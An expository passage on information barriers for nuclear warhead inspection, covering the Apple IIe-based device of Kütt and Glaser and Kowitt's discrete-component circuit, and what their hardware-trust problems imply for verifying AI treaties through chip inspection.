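Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier for warhead inspections from an Apple IIe computer, whose 1970s processor, the 6502, has 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip and reconstructed its entire circuit. The chip was designed before anyone had planned such an inspection, so its designers are very unlikely to have planted a backdoor for one.

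The device sorts gamma rays into 12 energy bands and compares the counts with a template recorded from a trusted object:

*χ*² = Σ (*Mᵢ* − *Tᵢ*)² / *Tᵢ*

*Mᵢ* is the measured count in band *i* and *Tᵢ* is the template's count. A larger total means the object resembles the template less. Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt source as the genuine object and added a weak caesium source to imitate a fake. They measured each 150 times, for two to three minutes at a typical inspection's count rate, and the two sets of results were clearly separate.

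Kütt and Glaser's prototype showed that an old processor could do the work, but not that an inspector could trust a particular device. Manufacturers still make the 6502, so someone could put a modern chip with extra logic in an old-looking package. Kütt and Glaser planned to look into X-ray microscopy and ways to confirm a chip's age. The prototype also used a ready-made power supply and a separate chip to digitise the detector's signals, and both would need inspection.

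Kowitt and colleagues removed the processor. Their barrier has about 500 separate parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to inspect individually. Only 15 of them handle the sensitive raw signal. The circuit counts neutrons that arrive within chosen time windows and displays the total on a row of lights.

In a test with two windows, the ratio of counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. The difference was about six times its standard error. The researchers have not yet tested fakes with the right material in the wrong shape, and they leave inspecting the detector, cables and power supply to future work. Changing what the circuit measures requires adjusting or rebuilding it by hand.

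They suggest that the inspector supply *n* copies of the equipment. The host would take apart all but two and use the remaining pair interchangeably. They put the chance of an undetected substitution at

*p* = 2 / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

With ten copies, the formula gives about a 2 per cent chance that the host spares two particular copies. But if the inspector rigged only one copy, and one is enough to leak the secret, the host would spare that copy 20 per cent of the time (2/*n*). An auditor choosing accelerators for inspection has the same problem.

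Other researchers have tried to avoid electronics in the sensitive part of the measurement. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) used neutron detectors made of tiny superheated droplets to confirm that two objects matched without revealing their shape or composition.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, draws a more hopeful lesson from the nuclear precedent. He found no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each type he studied, although weaker predecessors had missed secret nuclear facilities. He argues that, with preparation, the main problems of verifying AI agreements through chips could become no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed. But that preparation includes developing secure ways to inspect the hardware, a problem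 the designers of information barriers have not solved. The successful nuclear systems relied mostly on declarations, site visits, satellites and simple measurements.

Warhead inspectors also have an advantage over AI inspectors in that their measuring device can be slow. A training accelerator could not work with only 4,237 transistors, but a processor that simple could handle some steps of an AI inspection. At 1 MHz, a 6502 could compare two 256-bit hashes in about half a millisecond, so it could check the results of 3,000 replayed training steps in under two seconds. It would be far too slow to compute those hashes from the training data or to monitor a fast network link. Those jobs would still need modern chips, and rival states would have to cross-check them.
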